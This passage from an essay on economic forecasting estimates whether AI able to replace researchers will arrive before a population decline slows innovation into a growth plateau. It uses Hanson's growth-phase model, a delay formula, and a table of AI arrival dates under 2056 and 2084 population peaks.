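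A simple base rate for new growth phases depends almost entirely on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. In Hanson's preferred model, hunting and farming together lasted about two million years, and each ended in a transition. That is one transition per million years, or a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. It is also one transition about every eight doublings, which at the present pace of 24 years per doubling gives a chance of about 5 per cent per decade. The two estimates differ by a factor of 5,000, and two transitions are too few to show which measure is right.

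Direct evidence can easily outweigh such a starting point. Suppose someone accepts the 5 per cent figure, then observes AI progress that would be 20 times as likely if a new phase were about to begin as if one were not. The chance rises to 51 per cent. People can reasonably dispute the factor of 20, but more precise population figures for 5000 BC would not settle that dispute, because it is about AI.

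### AI against the population clock

Whether a plateau comes first depends on when AI can replace researchers and when the population starts to decline. The low projection puts the population peak at 2056, and the UN puts it at 2084. AI that arrives before the peak would avoid the plateau. Forecasts that put its arrival after the peak may be too early, because most forecasts assume that AI research continues at about its present pace, and a shrinking population would slow that research.

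Hanson's assumptions about innovation make it possible to estimate the delay. Suppose that when the decline begins, researchers are still n normal years of work away from AI that can replace them. If output has been doubling every D years and now halves every H years, the remaining work takes

t = −H log₂(1 − (D/H)(2^(n/D) − 1)) years.

If the expression inside the outer brackets is zero or less, the shrinking economy never finishes the work. The table uses Hanson's D of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60 years.

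| AI date if research keeps its normal pace | Actual date, decline from 2056 | Actual date, decline from 2084 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| 2065 | 2067 | 2065 |
| 2080 | 2100 | 2080 |
| 2090 | 2152 | 2091 |
| 2100 | not before population recovers | 2107 |
| 2120 | not before population recovers | 2198 |

A new growth phase that began around 2030 would start well before the plateau. Even if the AI Futures Project's forecasts were twenty years too early, AI would still arrive before the lower population peak. A deliberate pause of five or ten years wouldn't change this either.

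Results for the middle dates are mixed. Growth also skips the plateau if AI arrives in 2050, the panel's conditional median. If the normal-pace date is 2080, the result depends on which peak is used. With the UN's peak, AI arrives just in time to prevent a plateau. With the lower one, it arrives in 2100, after innovation has slowed for 44 years to about 30 per cent of its normal pace. That would be a short plateau, or at least a long and noticeable slowdown.

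For late dates, slightly harder work can delay the new growth phase by centuries. Suppose population peaks in 2056. Work that would finish in 2090 at the normal pace would actually finish in 2152, and adding five years of work at that pace would move the finish to about 2213. Work that would finish in 2100 at the normal pace would never finish unless population recovered first, which could take two or three centuries and make the plateau long.

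The table probably overstates the delay, because AI research employs a tiny share of the world's people and could keep hiring while the population fell. AI that does part of the research would also reduce the delay. A slower decline would leave more time: with a halving time of 120 years, the latest normal-pace date that is still achievable moves from 2099 to 2118 for the lower peak. However, a slump in investment or a shortage of chips could delay AI even if the number of researchers grew.

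The lag between capable AI and faster output matters mainly if AI arrives at one of the middle dates. If AI could replace researchers in 2030 and the economy took 25 years to respond, output would still speed up by 2055. If AI arrived in 2050 with the same lag, output would not speed up until 2075, almost two decades after the lower peak. Technology could keep advancing in the meantime, because machines would already be doing research, but total output could stagnate as the number of workers fell.

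The lag could be longer for research that requires physical experiments. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks, so a system could meet it and still rely on people to run experiments. If we assume that AGI as the panel defines it could replace researchers, the panel's answers imply about a 60 per cent chance that it arrives by 2065, early enough to avoid or nearly avoid a plateau in both columns. They also imply a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. In that case, the length of the plateau would depend mostly on how soon the population peaked and how fast it then fell.
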